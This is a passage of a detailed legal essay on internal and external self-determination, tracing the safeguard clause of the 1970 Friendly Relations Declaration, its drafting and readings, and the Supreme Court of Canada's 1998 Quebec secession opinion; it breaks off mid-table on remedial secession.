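# Internal self-determination: a people's share in government without a right to leave

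## What internal and external self-determination mean

Self-determination is a people's right to freely determine its political status and its economic, social and cultural development. International lawyers divide it into two kinds. Internal self-determination is a people's pursuit of its own development within an existing state, through representation, equal rights and often some autonomy. External self-determination is a people's choice of its status in relation to other states, which may be independence, association or merger with another state, or some other status.

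The distinction matters most when a people wants to secede. Suppose a clear majority in a province with its own language and history votes in a referendum to leave. The central government's lawyers can reply that the people of the province already have self-determination, because they elect members of the national parliament, some of them sit in the cabinet, they run their own schools, and nobody bars them from office. On that view, the government may have to deal with the vote politically, but the vote creates no right to independence under international law. The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned along these lines about Quebec in 1998. People who voted for independence may well feel that this reasoning doesn't address their demand for a state of their own.

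### The Charter and the Covenants

Article 1(2) of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, says that one of the UN's purposes is to develop friendly relations among nations based on "equal rights and self-determination of peoples". Article 55 repeats the phrase as a basis for the UN's economic and social work. Neither article defines self-determination. *The Right to Self-Determination* (1981), Cristescu's study for the UN, recounts that the phrase was missing from the earlier draft, the Dumbarton Oaks Proposals, and that the four governments that sponsored the San Francisco conference added it there.

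Delegates drafting the UN Charter disagreed about how much they were conceding by recognizing self-determination. Some wanted the principle stated clearly because it matched what peoples everywhere desired. Others accepted it only as "the right of self-government of peoples and not the right of secession". Belgium objected that "peoples" seemed to mean national groups that do not coincide with a state's population, and that basing friendly relations on their rights would invite outside intervention. It proposed different wording, which more than two thirds of the committee rejected. Both the internal reading of self-determination and the worry that the text permits more therefore date back to the drafting of the Charter.

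Self-determination is a principle in the UN Charter, and states later made it a treaty right. In February 1952 the General Assembly decided that the planned human rights treaties should include an article on it. Those treaties became the two Covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, which bind the states that have joined them. Both contain the same Article 1, under which all peoples "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The article does not limit the right to colonies or mention leaving a state.

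### Who counts as a people

No treaty defines a "people". Lawyers usually look for some mixture of shared history, language, culture and attachment to a territory, along with the members' own belief that they are a people. These criteria are loose enough that a government and a separatist movement can apply them in good faith and disagree. Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, observed that the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people are. In 1954 the UN Commission on Human Rights proposed a special body to examine the concept, among other things. The General Assembly's 1957 resolution on self-determination still did not define the term.

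The meaning of internal self-determination depends on whether a people can be smaller than the population of a state. If it cannot, the province in the example has no claim of its own, and internal self-determination means that the nation as a whole chooses its government. Torroja Mateu (2022) defends this reading in *Self-determination and Access to Independence under Current International Law*, arguing that states settled the principle in the 1960s and 1970s and gave the internal right to a state's whole population, and that scholars have since lost sight of this. The Supreme Court of Canada, however, accepted that a people may be only part of a state's population. This broader reading makes the province's case hard, because the province then has a right to self-determination but cannot use it to leave.

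### Why colonies could leave

The Assembly had a much simpler answer for colonies. On 14 December 1960 it adopted Resolution 1514, the declaration on independence for colonial countries and peoples, by 89 votes to none with nine abstentions. *An analysis of the 1969 Act of Free Choice in West Papua* notes that the declaration contains the same sentence quoted above from the Covenants, which were then still in draft. Colonial states were to hand over all powers "without any conditions or reservations", and could not argue that a territory lacked the economy or schooling for independence. But in paragraph 6 the Assembly condemned any attempt to break up an existing country, in whole or in part.

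So a people's prospects depended on whether its territory was a colony or part of a country. The next day the Assembly adopted a test for this in Resolution 1541, *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation exists* (1960). The obligation was to send the UN information on territories whose peoples did not yet govern themselves. Portugal sent none, since it described Angola, Mozambique and its other possessions as overseas provinces. Under the resolution, the obligation presumptively applies to a territory that is geographically separate from the country that administers it and ethnically or culturally distinct. Evidence that the administering state arbitrarily keeps the territory in a subordinate position strengthens the presumption.

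Lawyers nicknamed this requirement of geographic separation the salt-water test, because the separation was usually an ocean. Belgium had argued in the 1950s that peoples inside independent states, such as Native Americans in the United States, could also live in colonial subjection, and that UN supervision should extend to them. Belgium still ruled the Congo and had its own reasons for wanting other states to share the embarrassment, but the argument does not depend on that motive. It is hard to see why subjection should be considered worse when the rulers are overseas.

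The better defence of the line between colonies and provinces is that independence affects the existing state's territory differently in each case. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (the Friendly Relations Declaration, 1970) gives a colony's territory a status "separate and distinct" from that of the state administering it. The administering state therefore loses none of its own legal territory when a colony becomes independent, whereas a state does lose part of its territory when a province leaves. Torroja Mateu goes further and objects to calling decolonisation secession at all, arguing that a colonial people restores a sovereignty that was its own and so needs no exception to territorial integrity (a state's legal protection against losing territory). This explains the legal difference well enough,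 but it does little to justify treating a conquered people differently because its conqueror was a neighbouring state.

Resolution 1541 also fixed three ways in which a colony could reach full self-government:

- It could become a sovereign independent state.
- It could enter free association with an independent state. Its people must choose this by an informed and democratic process, they write their own internal constitution, and they keep the freedom to change the arrangement later.
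- It could integrate with an independent state. The two peoples must then have complete equality, with the same citizenship and the same chance of taking part in the executive, the legislature and the courts. The territory must already have free political institutions, and its people must have agreed in a vote open to all adults, knowing what the change would mean.

The principles on integration do not include a freedom to reconsider. A people that integrates is in roughly the same position as the province in the example, with an equal share in government and no stated right to leave, except that it was first asked whether it wanted to integrate. In 1970 the Assembly added a fourth outcome, "any other political status freely determined by a people".

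### Where the two adjectives come from

According to Cristescu, a delegate at the Assembly's 1951–52 session described the right as having two aspects, self-government at home and independence abroad. Kalana Senaratne's chapter *A History of Internal Self-determination* (2021) traces the contrast between "internal" and "external" slightly further back, to the Netherlands in the 1940s and the loss of Indonesia.

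Dutch and Indonesian delegations met at The Hague from August to November 1949 to arrange the transfer of sovereignty to a new federation. The Indonesians' draft constitution let the population of each territory decide democratically what place the territory would have in the federation. The United Nations Commission for Indonesia's *Special Report to the Security Council* (1949) calls this the internal right of self-determination, and calls a population's right to detach its territory from the federation the external right. The draft did not provide for the external right.

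The Dutch, the colonial power, wanted a right to secede from the Indonesian federation once it became sovereign. The Indonesian delegates, whose own country was leaving the Dutch empire, opposed this. In a session that lasted until 2:30 a.m. on 31 October, they insisted that the sovereign federation would admit no right of "external self-determination or secession", as Chapin (1949) reported in a telegram, *The Ambassador in the Netherlands (Chapin) to the Secretary of State*. The Dutch chairman understood them to have accepted internal self-determination.

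On the last day both sides agreed to a compromise proposed by the UN commission. Plebiscites could settle whether a territory became a component state of the federation, and a component state that declined to ratify the final constitution could negotiate a special relationship with Indonesia and the Netherlands. The commission had advised against giving smaller areas this option because it feared that a wider right would encourage rebels just as the new government took over. Who counted as a people was again in dispute. Organisations from Minahassa, in the north of Celebes, refused to appear before the sub-committee hearing minor claimants because they considered themselves the delegates of a people and entitled to a full seat. The federation lasted less than a year. In August 1950 Indonesian leaders replaced it with a unitary republic, removing the federal structure on which the internal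 right depended.

Dutch diplomats also influenced the next document to use the two terms together, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975), which thirty-five states from both sides of the Cold War signed at Helsinki. Under its Principle VIII, all peoples always have the right to determine, "when and as they wish", their "internal and external political status". The Soviet Union had maintained that a people could use this right only once, so Eastern Europeans, having chosen socialism, could not choose again. *The Dutch fight alone* (Lamberti, 2023) uses the Dutch delegation's archives to trace how the delegation got "always" and "when and as they wish" into the draft, mostly without help from its allies.

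The negotiators did not mean that sentence to permit secession, though it can look that way when read alone. Lamberti found that they had agreed to give the right only to the entire population of a sovereign state, and not to national minorities. Canada, Yugoslavia and other states with restive minorities had asked for a provision to balance the right, and the first paragraph of Principle VIII accordingly ties it to the norms on territorial integrity. The Final Act is in any case a political commitment, not a treaty.

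The UN General Assembly's Friendly Relations Declaration, on which most of the later legal argument depends, never calls self-determination "internal" or "external". The words appear in "external interference" and in a state's "internal or external affairs", but those phrases concern outside meddling. Lawyers have read the distinction into the Declaration, chiefly from a paragraph that protects the territory of states whose government represents the whole people.

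Definitions also differ on how much say in government a people must have to count as internally self-determining. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave a demanding definition in 1995, which appears in the University of Florence's *Partial explanation of the right to internal self-determination*. It requires "authentic self-government", with a real choice of political and economic regime that is not limited to what one political camp offers. A government that only avoids excluding people from office because of race or religion would fall well short of this.

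### Secession, autonomy, representation and emigration

Arguments about exit often slide between four things that the province in the example might want, or that its inhabitants might do.

Secession is the withdrawal of a territory and its population from a state, to form a new state or join another. That population includes people who voted against leaving, unless they move. Secession is unilateral when the territory secedes without first negotiating with the rest of the state.

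Internal self-determination includes both autonomy and representation, and a state can grant either without the other. Autonomy gives a province a defined power to make and apply its own laws, on subjects such as schools or policing, while remaining within the state's existing borders. Representation means influence in the capital, through seats in parliament, ministers and judges. A province may have a great deal of autonomy and very little influence in the capital. A people can also fill every seat its numbers entitle it to, yet lose every vote it cares about and have no legislature at home.

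Emigration is a matter for individuals. Article 12 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, though other countries generally have no duty to admit them. A teacher who moves abroad from the province does not change its status. Even if all her neighbours followed her, the province would not have seceded.

### The same rule for the whole world

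These rules developed in a world of many states, where a people that may not leave can still appeal to foreign governments, and its members can still move elsewhere. A global order without exit would be a single authority over the whole world that no community may lawfully leave. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. If one ruled such an order, it could offer peoples roughly what international law now requires of states, which is their own laws on some matters and a share in decisions on the rest, but no right to leave. Whether this would respect their self-determination depends on what justifies denying exit today, and on whether those reasons would still hold under such a ruler.

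## The safeguard clause of the 1970 Declaration, phrase by phrase

Lawyers who deny that a province may leave by its own decision usually rely on one sentence of the Friendly Relations Declaration, which they call the safeguard clause. It is the seventh of eight paragraphs on self-determination in the official text, published in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1970). Roughly, it means that nobody may read the earlier paragraphs as permission to break up a state that complies with self-determination and so has a government representing its whole people, whatever their race, creed or colour. Lawyers who think that an oppressed people may leave rely on the same sentence, because it protects a state only on that condition, and some governments plainly fail it.

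The earlier paragraphs contain much that a separatist could quote. They repeat the right of all peoples to determine their political status, and they allow a people to seek and receive support from abroad if a government uses force to deny it this right. The wording does not limit "all peoples" to those in colonies.

### How the committee drafted it

In 1963 the General Assembly set up a Special Committee to spell out principles of the UN Charter in more detail. The committee's first session, in Mexico City in 1964, covered four principles but not self-determination. It took up self-determination in 1966, when it had thirty-one member states, and made little progress for three years. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Special Committee on Principles of International Law* (1970), the members had three rival drafts in 1966, from Czechoslovakia, from the United States and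 from thirteen mostly African and Asian states, and could not combine them. In 1967 the drafters agreed on so little that they thought it hardly worth reporting to the full committee, and in 1968 they ran out of time.

Koskenniemi and Kari (2020), in *Sovereign Equality*, describe the Declaration as part of an effort by the decolonised countries, by then a majority of the UN, to make the Charter serve their own objectives. Many Western governments wanted little more than a restatement of the Charter. Governments did not divide the same way on self-determination, because many of the new states had several peoples inside borders that a colonial power had drawn. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Sixth Committee* (1969) summarises a debate late that year in which some delegates held that peoples in multinational states had the right too, including the freedom to secede. Others feared that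 secessionists would abuse the principle to break up such states, and refused to extend it to tribal, ethnic or religious groups.

Earlier in 1969 the Special Committee had discussed two versions of what became the clause but did not agree to include either. Under the first, which resembled earlier American and British drafts, a state would be deemed to satisfy the principle if it had a representative government that functioned as such for every distinct people in its territory. The second required only a representative government, with "democratic" as a bracketed alternative, and provided that nobody could use the Declaration to legitimise breaking up such a state. A separate proposal would have limited self-determination to colonies, trust territories, zones of military occupation, and territories that met a version of the salt-water test. This would have excluded nearly all provinces,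 but it also failed to win agreement.

At Geneva in the spring of 1970 the Italian delegation offered a single text to replace all of these, and the Lebanese delegation proposed an addition to it. The condition that a state has to meet changed as follows:

| Text | Whom the government must represent | Distinctions it may not make |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 1969 | "all distinct peoples within their territory" | none listed |
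| Second version, 1969 | not specified | none listed |
| Italian proposal, 1970 | "the whole of their population" | none listed |
| Lebanese amendment, 1970 | the same, "including the indigenous population" | race, creed or colour |
| Declaration, 1970 | "the whole people belonging to the territory" | race, creed or colour |
| Vienna Declaration, 1993, and anniversary declaration, 1995 | "the whole people belonging to the territory" | any kind |

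Some delegates did not want a clause at all. One argued in April 1970 that the right to self-determination was inalienable, that the clause would weaken the Declaration's other protections of territorial integrity, and that secession was in any case a matter for a state's constitution. Another replied that self-determination, unlike the other principles, gave rights to peoples and not to states. This delegate added that any group could claim the right, since nobody had defined "people", and that a national constitution could not protect a state internationally.

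A working group under a Canadian chairman produced the final wording. The Italian delegate credited Canada, Nigeria, Lebanon, Syria, India, the United Arab Republic (Egypt), the United States and the Soviet Union with helping to shape it. Since the committee worked by consensus, any of these states could have delayed a text that openly contradicted its view.

On 1 May 1970, the last day of the session, delegates explained what they thought they had agreed to. The Indian delegate said that self-determination did not apply to sovereign states, to integral parts of their territory or to a section of a people, and welcomed the draft's recognition of this. The American delegate said that it was a universal right of all peoples, and that to fulfil its obligations a state had to have a government representing all the relevant people. Both were praising the same text, but neither could have had their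 own reading written into it, and ruling out either reading would probably have cost the committee its consensus. The Italian delegate, whose own proposal lay behind the clause, complained more generally that some delegations had pushed for compromise at the expense of clarity and certainty. Koskenniemi and Kari likewise take the vagueness of many of the Declaration's provisions as a sign of how little its makers agreed on.

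### From "nothing" to "colour"

The opening words, "nothing in the foregoing paragraphs shall be construed as authorizing or encouraging", limit how the Declaration can be interpreted, so that a separatist movement cannot cite it as permission to secede. They do not prohibit secession or cancel a right to leave that a people has from another source, such as its own country's constitution. "Encouraging" goes further than "authorizing". Without it, a foreign government that armed separatists in a neighbouring country might have cited the paragraph on outside support as justification.

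The next phrase describes action that would "dismember or impair, totally or in part" a state's territorial integrity or political unity. The Italian proposal had only "impair". Adding "dismember" makes it harder to argue that the drafters were thinking of lesser injuries than secession, and "in part" covers the departure of a single province. "Political unity" is less clear. A centralising government could claim that a provincial parliament impairs it. But that reading would defeat much of internal self-determination, and the Declaration's general part requires each principle to be read in the context of the others. Separation by agreement falls outside the clause because the state itself permits it.

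The clause protects states "conducting themselves in compliance with the principle of equal rights and self-determination". The present tense implies that a state has to go on complying, and that it could lose the protection and later regain it. No court or UN body is responsible for deciding when this has happened. The standard is also very wide, because a state must comply with self-determination "as described above", and the paragraphs above include duties to promote human rights and to end colonialism speedily. In 1970 Portugal was fighting wars to keep Angola and Mozambique, so the clause, read literally, would have withdrawn its protection from Portugal's European territory as well, a result that probably no one intended.

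Much of the later disagreement is about the word "thus" in "and thus possessed of a government representing the whole people". Under the Italian proposal, a state with a representative government counted as complying with self-determination, so representation was enough. The final text reverses the inference, going from compliance to representation. "Thus" could mean that compliance consists in representation, in which case little has changed. It could also mean that representation is only one result of compliance, and then a government that gave a people its fair share of seats might still fail to comply by suppressing that people's cultural development. The Italian delegate continued to describe the paragraph as one under which representative government fulfilled the principle. The American delegate described representation as something a state needed to meet its obligations, which leaves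 room for other requirements.

The phrase "whole people" is singular. The version with "all distinct peoples" would have required a government to represent each of them. Under the final wording, a small people can count as represented because it belongs to a larger whole, even if the rest of that whole always outvotes it. This is good but not conclusive evidence for Torroja Mateu's view that the internal right belongs to a state's entire population, because the Declaration still gives the right to "all peoples" without limiting each state to one.

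The word "representing" does not have to mean "elected". Several one-party states sat on the committee and accepted the draft, from which the bracketed word "democratic" had disappeared. The clause does not say how to measure representation, whether by seats, ministers, or influence over decisions. A government could be representative because it resembles the population, because the population chose it, or because it acts in the population's interests, and it can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

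The phrase "belonging to the territory" also raises the question of who counts as its people. The Polish delegate supported the phrase because it took account of the actual situations in the Near East and Africa. A plausible explanation is that people expelled from a territory can still belong to it, while settlers who rule a territory are only part of its people. The Egyptian delegate said that self-determination covered a people uprooted from its homeland and denied return, but did not connect this to the phrase. Poland also had its own concern about expulsion, and its delegate insisted that the words could never support territorial claims or "revisionist propaganda" against existing frontiers. The Czechoslovak delegate agreed, with western countries in mind.

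The last words, on race, creed and colour, come from the Lebanese amendment, though its mention of an indigenous population was dropped. The list omits language, ethnicity, national origin and political opinion. "Creed" usually means religion, but it could be read to include political belief. A state that allowed only one party in government would then have difficulty satisfying the clause, and several of the states that accepted the wording had this restriction.

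### From a lost protection to a right to leave

Lawyers who find a right of secession in the clause argue from the opposite case. If a representative state enjoys protection, then an unrepresentative one must lose it, and its excluded people may go. Set out in full, the argument needs these steps:

1. The clause protects the territorial integrity of states that comply with self-determination and have a representative government.
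2. It protects only those states.
3. A particular state shuts a group out of government, and so lacks the protection.
4. The group is a people, and the Declaration gives every people a right to determine its political status, up to and including independence.
5. Nothing else in international law prevents the group from using that right to leave.
6. The group therefore has a right to secede.

The Dutch delegate tried to rule out in advance the inference that, because the clause protects representative states, it protects only those states. He called arguments from the opposite case dubious in international law generally and inadmissible for this Declaration, since different groups had negotiated its parts at different sessions and omissions in it meant little. His warning is fair for most of the Declaration but has less force here, because a working group had bargained over this paragraph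 and its condition had been in dispute for at least a year. If unrepresentative states have exactly the same protection, it is hard to see why the drafters fought over the condition.

Even if the clause's protection lapses, that alone does not create a right to leave. Suppose a law bars lawsuits against doctors who follow an approved procedure. A doctor who departs from the procedure loses the immunity, but the patient still needs legal grounds to sue. Similarly, an excluded people needs a source outside the clause for its right to secede. The obvious source is the grant to "all peoples", which is why the argument depends so heavily on whether the group is a people in the relevant sense. On the Indian delegate's view, the group is only a section of a people, so it cannot rely on that grant.

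The exchange of April 1970 supports the secessionist's argument. The delegate who defended the clause said that, without it, the principle would make it very easy to disrupt a state, because any group could claim to be a people. That only makes sense if the other paragraphs, without the clause, might authorise a group inside a state to break away. On this reading, the right already existed, and the clause suspends it for as long as the government behaves properly. The remark is the best drafting evidence for the argument from the opposite case. But it comes from one unnamed delegate defending a proposal, and he may have feared that people would misuse the text, not that it gave them a right to secede.

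The Declaration contains other obstacles. The paragraph after the clause requires every state to refrain from action aimed at disrupting the unity and territory of any other state, with no condition about representative government. The preamble treats attempts to break up a state as incompatible with the Charter, again without a condition. An excluded people might therefore have a right to leave that no foreign government could lawfully help it use. One can reply that the safeguard clause is more specific and should prevail over these general passages, or that recognising a new state once it exists is different from working to create it, but neither reply is in the text.

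The argument also does not settle who may secede. The condition applies to the state as a whole, so if a government excludes a people in the south, the clause, read literally, stops protecting the state's territory in the north too, including a province whose members fill half the cabinet. A sensible lawyer would limit the right to the excluded people, but would have to draw that limit from general ideas about remedies for wrongs. An excluded group that lives scattered across the country may have no territory of its own on which to form a state.

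The argument gives a good reason to think that the Declaration does not guarantee the borders of a government that shuts out part of its people. It does not show that the excluded people has a right to secede, which is what those who use the argument usually want to prove. Whether such a right exists depends on law outside the clause, including what states have done when such peoples tried to leave.

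### Narrow, middle and broad readings

On the narrow reading, a state fails the condition only if it keeps people out of government because of their race, creed or colour. The usual examples are South Africa and Rhodesia, where white minorities governed in 1970. The wording of the list supports this reading. The drafters knew the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the UN's 1948 statement of basic rights, which also lists language, political opinion and national origin, but they left those grounds out. On this reading, a state with equal voting rights and open access to office meets the condition, however discontented one of its provinces may be.

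Southern Africa is weak support for reading a right to secede into the clause. Most black South Africans wanted to govern South Africa rather than leave it. The white government promoted separate states for them, and when it declared one of these, Transkei, independent in 1976, the General Assembly rejected the declaration as invalid. So in the case that best fits the clause, the remedy for an unrepresentative government was a new government within the same borders.

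Cassese, whose demanding definition of internal self-determination appeared earlier, takes a middle position in *Self-Determination of Peoples* (1995). He accepts that the clause gives racial and religious groups a right of equal access to government, and that it implicitly allows secession in extreme cases. For secession, the central authorities must both persistently refuse to let the group participate and grossly and systematically violate its fundamental rights, and there must be no prospect of a peaceful settlement within the state. In his reading, a group does not qualify merely by being linguistic or national.

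Cassese's reading is attractive because it gives every part of the sentence a function. The condition can have consequences for a government, the list keeps its limits, and the duty to comply with self-determination "as described above" brings in the Declaration's paragraph on human rights. His threshold for secession is harder to find in the text, because neither gross violations nor failed negotiations appear in the clause. He arrives at these requirements by giving heavy weight to territorial integrity elsewhere in the Declaration, and a lawyer who weighed it differently could set the threshold higher or lower.

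The broad reading extends the condition to any people that a government denies representation, whatever the ground. Its supporters start from the main requirement, that a government comply with the principle of self-determination. They argue that because this principle protects "all peoples", a government violates it by excluding one of them because of its language, and that the closing words on race, creed and colour emphasize the rule rather than narrow it. "Race" may also have a broad meaning here, since the convention against racial discrimination that the General Assembly adopted in 1965 defines racial discrimination to include discrimination based on descent or national or ethnic origin. The drafting history weakens the broad reading, because "the whole people" replaced "all distinct peoples" in the text.

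These differences may matter little for the province in the first section. Its people already share in the national government, so the state probably meets the condition on all three readings, unless being outvoted counts as being unrepresented. A linguistic minority that a statute bars from public office is a harder case. The state keeps its protection on both the narrow reading and Cassese's, at least if "race" does not include ethnicity, but loses it on the broad reading.

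### "Without distinction of any kind"

Governments have restated the clause twice with a different ending. In June 1993 the World Conference on Human Rights adopted the Vienna Declaration, which protects states whose government represents the whole people "without distinction of any kind". The General Assembly used the same ending in October 1995, in its declaration for the UN's fiftieth anniversary. Both texts also drop the words "as described above", so they no longer tie compliance to a particular set of paragraphs.

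If the new ending changes the law, Cassese's restriction of the condition to racial and religious groups would lose its basis in the text. A government would also fail the condition by excluding people on grounds of language, national origin or political opinion. Many more governments, including one-party states, would risk losing the protection.

So many governments are unlikely to have exposed themselves like this without an argument. The Vienna text introduces the clause as "in accordance with" the 1970 Declaration, which suggests that the delegates meant to repeat the old rule. The familiar phrase "without distinction of any kind" comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and delegates to a human rights conference would naturally prefer it to a list that omitted sex and language. On this account, they updated the wording and gave little thought to secession.

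Taking the new words literally also produces strange results. Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, so the government before then surely made a distinction of some kind, but nobody would conclude that a canton had therefore acquired a right to leave Switzerland. This is a reason to doubt that failing the condition directly creates a right to secede. The rewording still matters, because it makes it harder to argue that a government may exclude a people because of its language and still claim to represent everyone.

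States left the condition out when they next protected territorial integrity in a major text on peoples' rights, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007). Under Article 46, nothing in that declaration authorises or encourages the dismemberment of sovereign and independent states, and the article does not mention their type of government. Supporters of the narrow reading can argue that governments never meant their borders to depend on the condition. Opponents can reply that governments know how to write an unconditional guarantee and did not write one in 1970, 1993 or 1995.

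### What the clause can bind anyone to

The General Assembly has no general power to make law for states. The Australian delegate said during the drafting that the Assembly's resolutions were recommendations. The Italian delegate would not accept the Declaration as either a statement of custom or an authoritative interpretation of the Charter, and the American delegate denied that it laid down *jus cogens*, the small class of rules from which states may never depart. The Venezuelan delegate thought the Declaration's principles did belong to that class. Under an Argentine formula between these positions, the Declaration was not mandatory in itself but rested on texts the committee had unanimously accepted as expressing international law.

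Later judges have come closest to the Argentine view. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice treated governments' consent to the Declaration as evidence that they accepted its rule against force as law. Customary international law requires both general practice and a belief among states that the practice is obligatory, and a resolution adopted by consensus can help show that belief. In 1998, the Supreme Court of Canada drew on the 1970 clause in a similar way, together with both later versions.

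Governments agreed by consensus, however, only that self-determination does not license the break-up of states that respect it, not that peoples may leave states that fail to. The Special Committee recorded that delegates' statements, including the Indian and Dutch ones, should be read together with the draft. The clause's protection of states' territory therefore has a much stronger claim to be customary law than the right to secede that some lawyers infer from its condition.

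The safeguard clause guides the interpretation of the Declaration, and the paragraph after it imposes a duty on "every State". Neither directly forbids the population of a province to declare independence. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice confirmed that the principle of territorial integrity is confined to relations between states. A people whose state is protected by the safeguard clause therefore has no right to secede under the Declaration, but it does not break international law merely by announcing its independence. Its own state may still treat the announcement as void, and other states have no duty to recognise it.

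## How the Supreme Court of Canada applied the distinction to Quebec

On 30 October 1995 the voters of Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, narrowly rejected a proposal that the province become sovereign after offering Canada a new economic and political partnership. According to Élections Québec's *1995 referendum on Québec’s accession to sovereignty*, the No side won 50.58 per cent of the valid votes on a turnout of 93.52 per cent. Its majority of 54,288 was smaller than the number of rejected ballots, 86,501. A bill before Quebec's legislature, the National Assembly, would have let the Assembly declare independence by itself. According to Pue (2012), in *Reference re*, a Quebec lawyer named Guy Bertrand challenged this plan in court before and after the vote, and in 1996 the federal government took up the issues he had raised and put three questions to the Supreme Court. It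 asked whether Quebec's institutions could take the province out of Canada unilaterally under the Canadian constitution, whether international law, including the right of self-determination, entitled them to do so, and which body of law would prevail in Canada if the two conflicted. Quebec's government refused to take part because it thought a federal court would favour the federal side, so the Court appointed a lawyer, André Joli-Coeur, as *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court") to argue the case for secession.

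The Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges gave their unanimous answers in *Reference re Secession of Quebec* on 20 August 1998. On the first question, they held that Quebec could not lawfully leave without negotiating, but that a clear vote to leave would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. On the second, they found no right to unilateral secession in international law, so they did not need to answer the third. The opinion is advisory, and a national court cannot settle international law for other states. Lawyers still study the second answer because judges have rarely had to apply the distinction between internal and external self-determination to a province of a working democracy.

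### Neither a right nor a ban

The judges began, at paragraph 111, by noting that the experts on both sides agreed that international law does not expressly give part of a state the right to secede unilaterally. Anyone who claims such a right must therefore argue either that the law permits whatever it does not forbid, or that the right follows from self-determination. Joli-Coeur argued that self-determination did not apply to Quebec's circumstances. He relied instead on the absence of a ban and on the prediction that other states would recognise Quebec once it controlled its territory.

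At paragraph 112 the judges agreed that international law does not explicitly ban unilateral secession. They thought a ban was partly implicit, though, because self-determination allows a people to secede only in exceptional circumstances. They added that the existing state's domestic law mostly determines whether a new state may form, and they had just held that Canada's constitution ruled out unilateral secession.

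The first part of this reasoning is sound, because the federal government had asked whether Quebec had a right to secede, and the absence of a ban only leaves a province free to try. The International Court of Justice later distinguished its Kosovo opinion from the Canadian one on this ground, because the General Assembly had asked it only whether a declaration of independence complied with international law. The appeal to domestic law is weaker, because if a state's constitution decided the matter, any state could abolish a people's right to leave by amending it. The judges avoided that result by making the point "subject to the right of peoples to self-determination", so their whole answer depended on what that right includes.

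### Who holds the right, and where

The judges said at paragraph 124 that a people can be only part of a state's population. The documents on self-determination also use the words "nation" and "state", which suggested to the judges that "people" means something different. They also argued that limiting the right to whole populations would largely duplicate the protection that states already have for their territory, and would frustrate the right's remedial purpose.

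This contradicts Torroja Mateu's view that states gave the internal right only to a state's population as a whole. The argument about duplication is not a strong reply to her, because the right would have a function even if only whole populations held it. Territorial integrity protects a dictatorship's borders as well as a democracy's, but a population's right to choose its government gives it a claim against a dictator. The remedial argument is better, because a minority that holds the right only as part of the whole population has no claim of its own against a majority that shuts it out.

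At paragraph 125 the judges accepted that much of Quebec's population shares features of a people, such as a common language and culture. They did not decide whether there was a Quebec people, or whether it would include everyone in the province or only some, because they thought Quebec would have no right to secede in any case. But they then considered whether "Quebecers" had access to government, and Quebecers may not be the same group as the people whose right is in question. If that people consists of French speakers, an English-speaking minister from Montreal is weak evidence that it takes part in government.

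The central statement is in paragraph 126, where the judges say that a people's self-determination is "normally fulfilled" internally, by pursuing its political, economic, social and cultural development within an existing state. They say a right to external self-determination arises only in the most extreme cases and under carefully defined circumstances. They define external self-determination by quoting the Friendly Relations Declaration's list of four outcomes, the first of which is independence.

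The Declaration, however, presents these as ways to implement self-determination in general, and nothing in the passage suggests that they are exceptional. "Normally" can't mean "in most cases" either, because most of the peoples whose self-determination the UN promoted after 1945 lived in colonies, and most of those colonies became independent. The word makes more sense as a default rule that peoples who already live in a state need a special reason to claim more than the internal right.

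The judges cited other texts to support this default. At paragraph 127, they noted that documents affirming self-determination also protect the territory of existing states. At paragraph 129, they read "external political status" in the Helsinki Final Act as a status that a people ordinarily expresses through the government of its existing state. On this reading, Quebecers help determine their external status by helping to elect the Canadian government, which conducts foreign policy. This sounds strained, but it fits Lamberti's finding that the Helsinki negotiators had agreed to give the right only to a state's entire population. It fits less well with the Court's own view that part of a population can be a people.

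At paragraph 130 the judges relied on the two Covenants, which they read as setting goals that a people can normally achieve inside a state. This is convincing for economic, social and cultural development, but less so for the freedom to determine a political status, which a people could reasonably understand to include independence. The main support for treating internal self-determination as the default therefore comes from the texts that protect territorial integrity, above all the safeguard clause.

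### A quotation that stops at "without distinction"

In paragraph 128, the judges quoted the safeguard clause as the shared wording of the 1970 Declaration, the 1993 Vienna Declaration and the UN's 1995 anniversary declaration. They ended the quotation with an ellipsis after "without distinction", omitting both the 1970 list of race, creed and colour and the later declarations' "of any kind".

The judges knew the later ending, since they had quoted the 1995 version in full at paragraph 120 and relied on the Vienna wording at paragraph 134. But they did not quote the 1970 list in their answer to the second question. When they applied the clause to Canada at paragraph 136, the English text again stopped at "without distinction", while the French text beside it in the official report has *sans distinction aucune*, meaning "without any distinction".

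The omission did not affect the result for Quebec, because the judges found that Canada was not excluding Quebecers on any ground. But it could mislead a lawyer who applies the opinion to a linguistic minority that a government bars from office, because the shortened quotation hides the dispute over whether the 1970 list covers such a group.

The judges changed the condition in other ways when they restated it at paragraph 130. In their version, a state earns protection for its territory if its government represents "the whole of the people or peoples" living there, equally and without discrimination, and if it respects self-determination in its internal arrangements. The judges restored the plural "peoples", which the drafters had dropped in 1970, but did not discuss that history. They also required respect for self-determination in addition to representation. The word "thus" in the 1970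 clause had left unclear whether a government could qualify by offering seats and nothing else, and the judges' version rules that out. This standard is stricter than the 1970 text clearly supports, but the judges did not apply it in full when they assessed Quebec's evidence.

### Two clear cases and a doubtful one

The judges accepted that a people may choose external self-determination in two cases. The first is when the people is under colonial rule. The judges said the right of colonial peoples to break away from an empire was undisputed but irrelevant to Quebec. The second is when a people is under "alien subjugation, domination or exploitation" outside a colonial setting. The judges later gave foreign military occupation as an example.

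The possible third case is a people whose own state blocks it from exercising self-determination internally, so that secession becomes its last resort. This is remedial secession. The judges described it four times, and the description changed:

| Paragraph | What happens to the people | Status of the right to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 134 | The state blocks its "meaningful exercise" of self-determination | Commentators assert it, and a complete blockage "may potentially" create it |
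| 135 | Its ability to exercise the right internally is "totally frustrated" | "Unclear" whether this is established law |
| 138 | A "definable group" lacks "meaningful access to government" | The people has the right |
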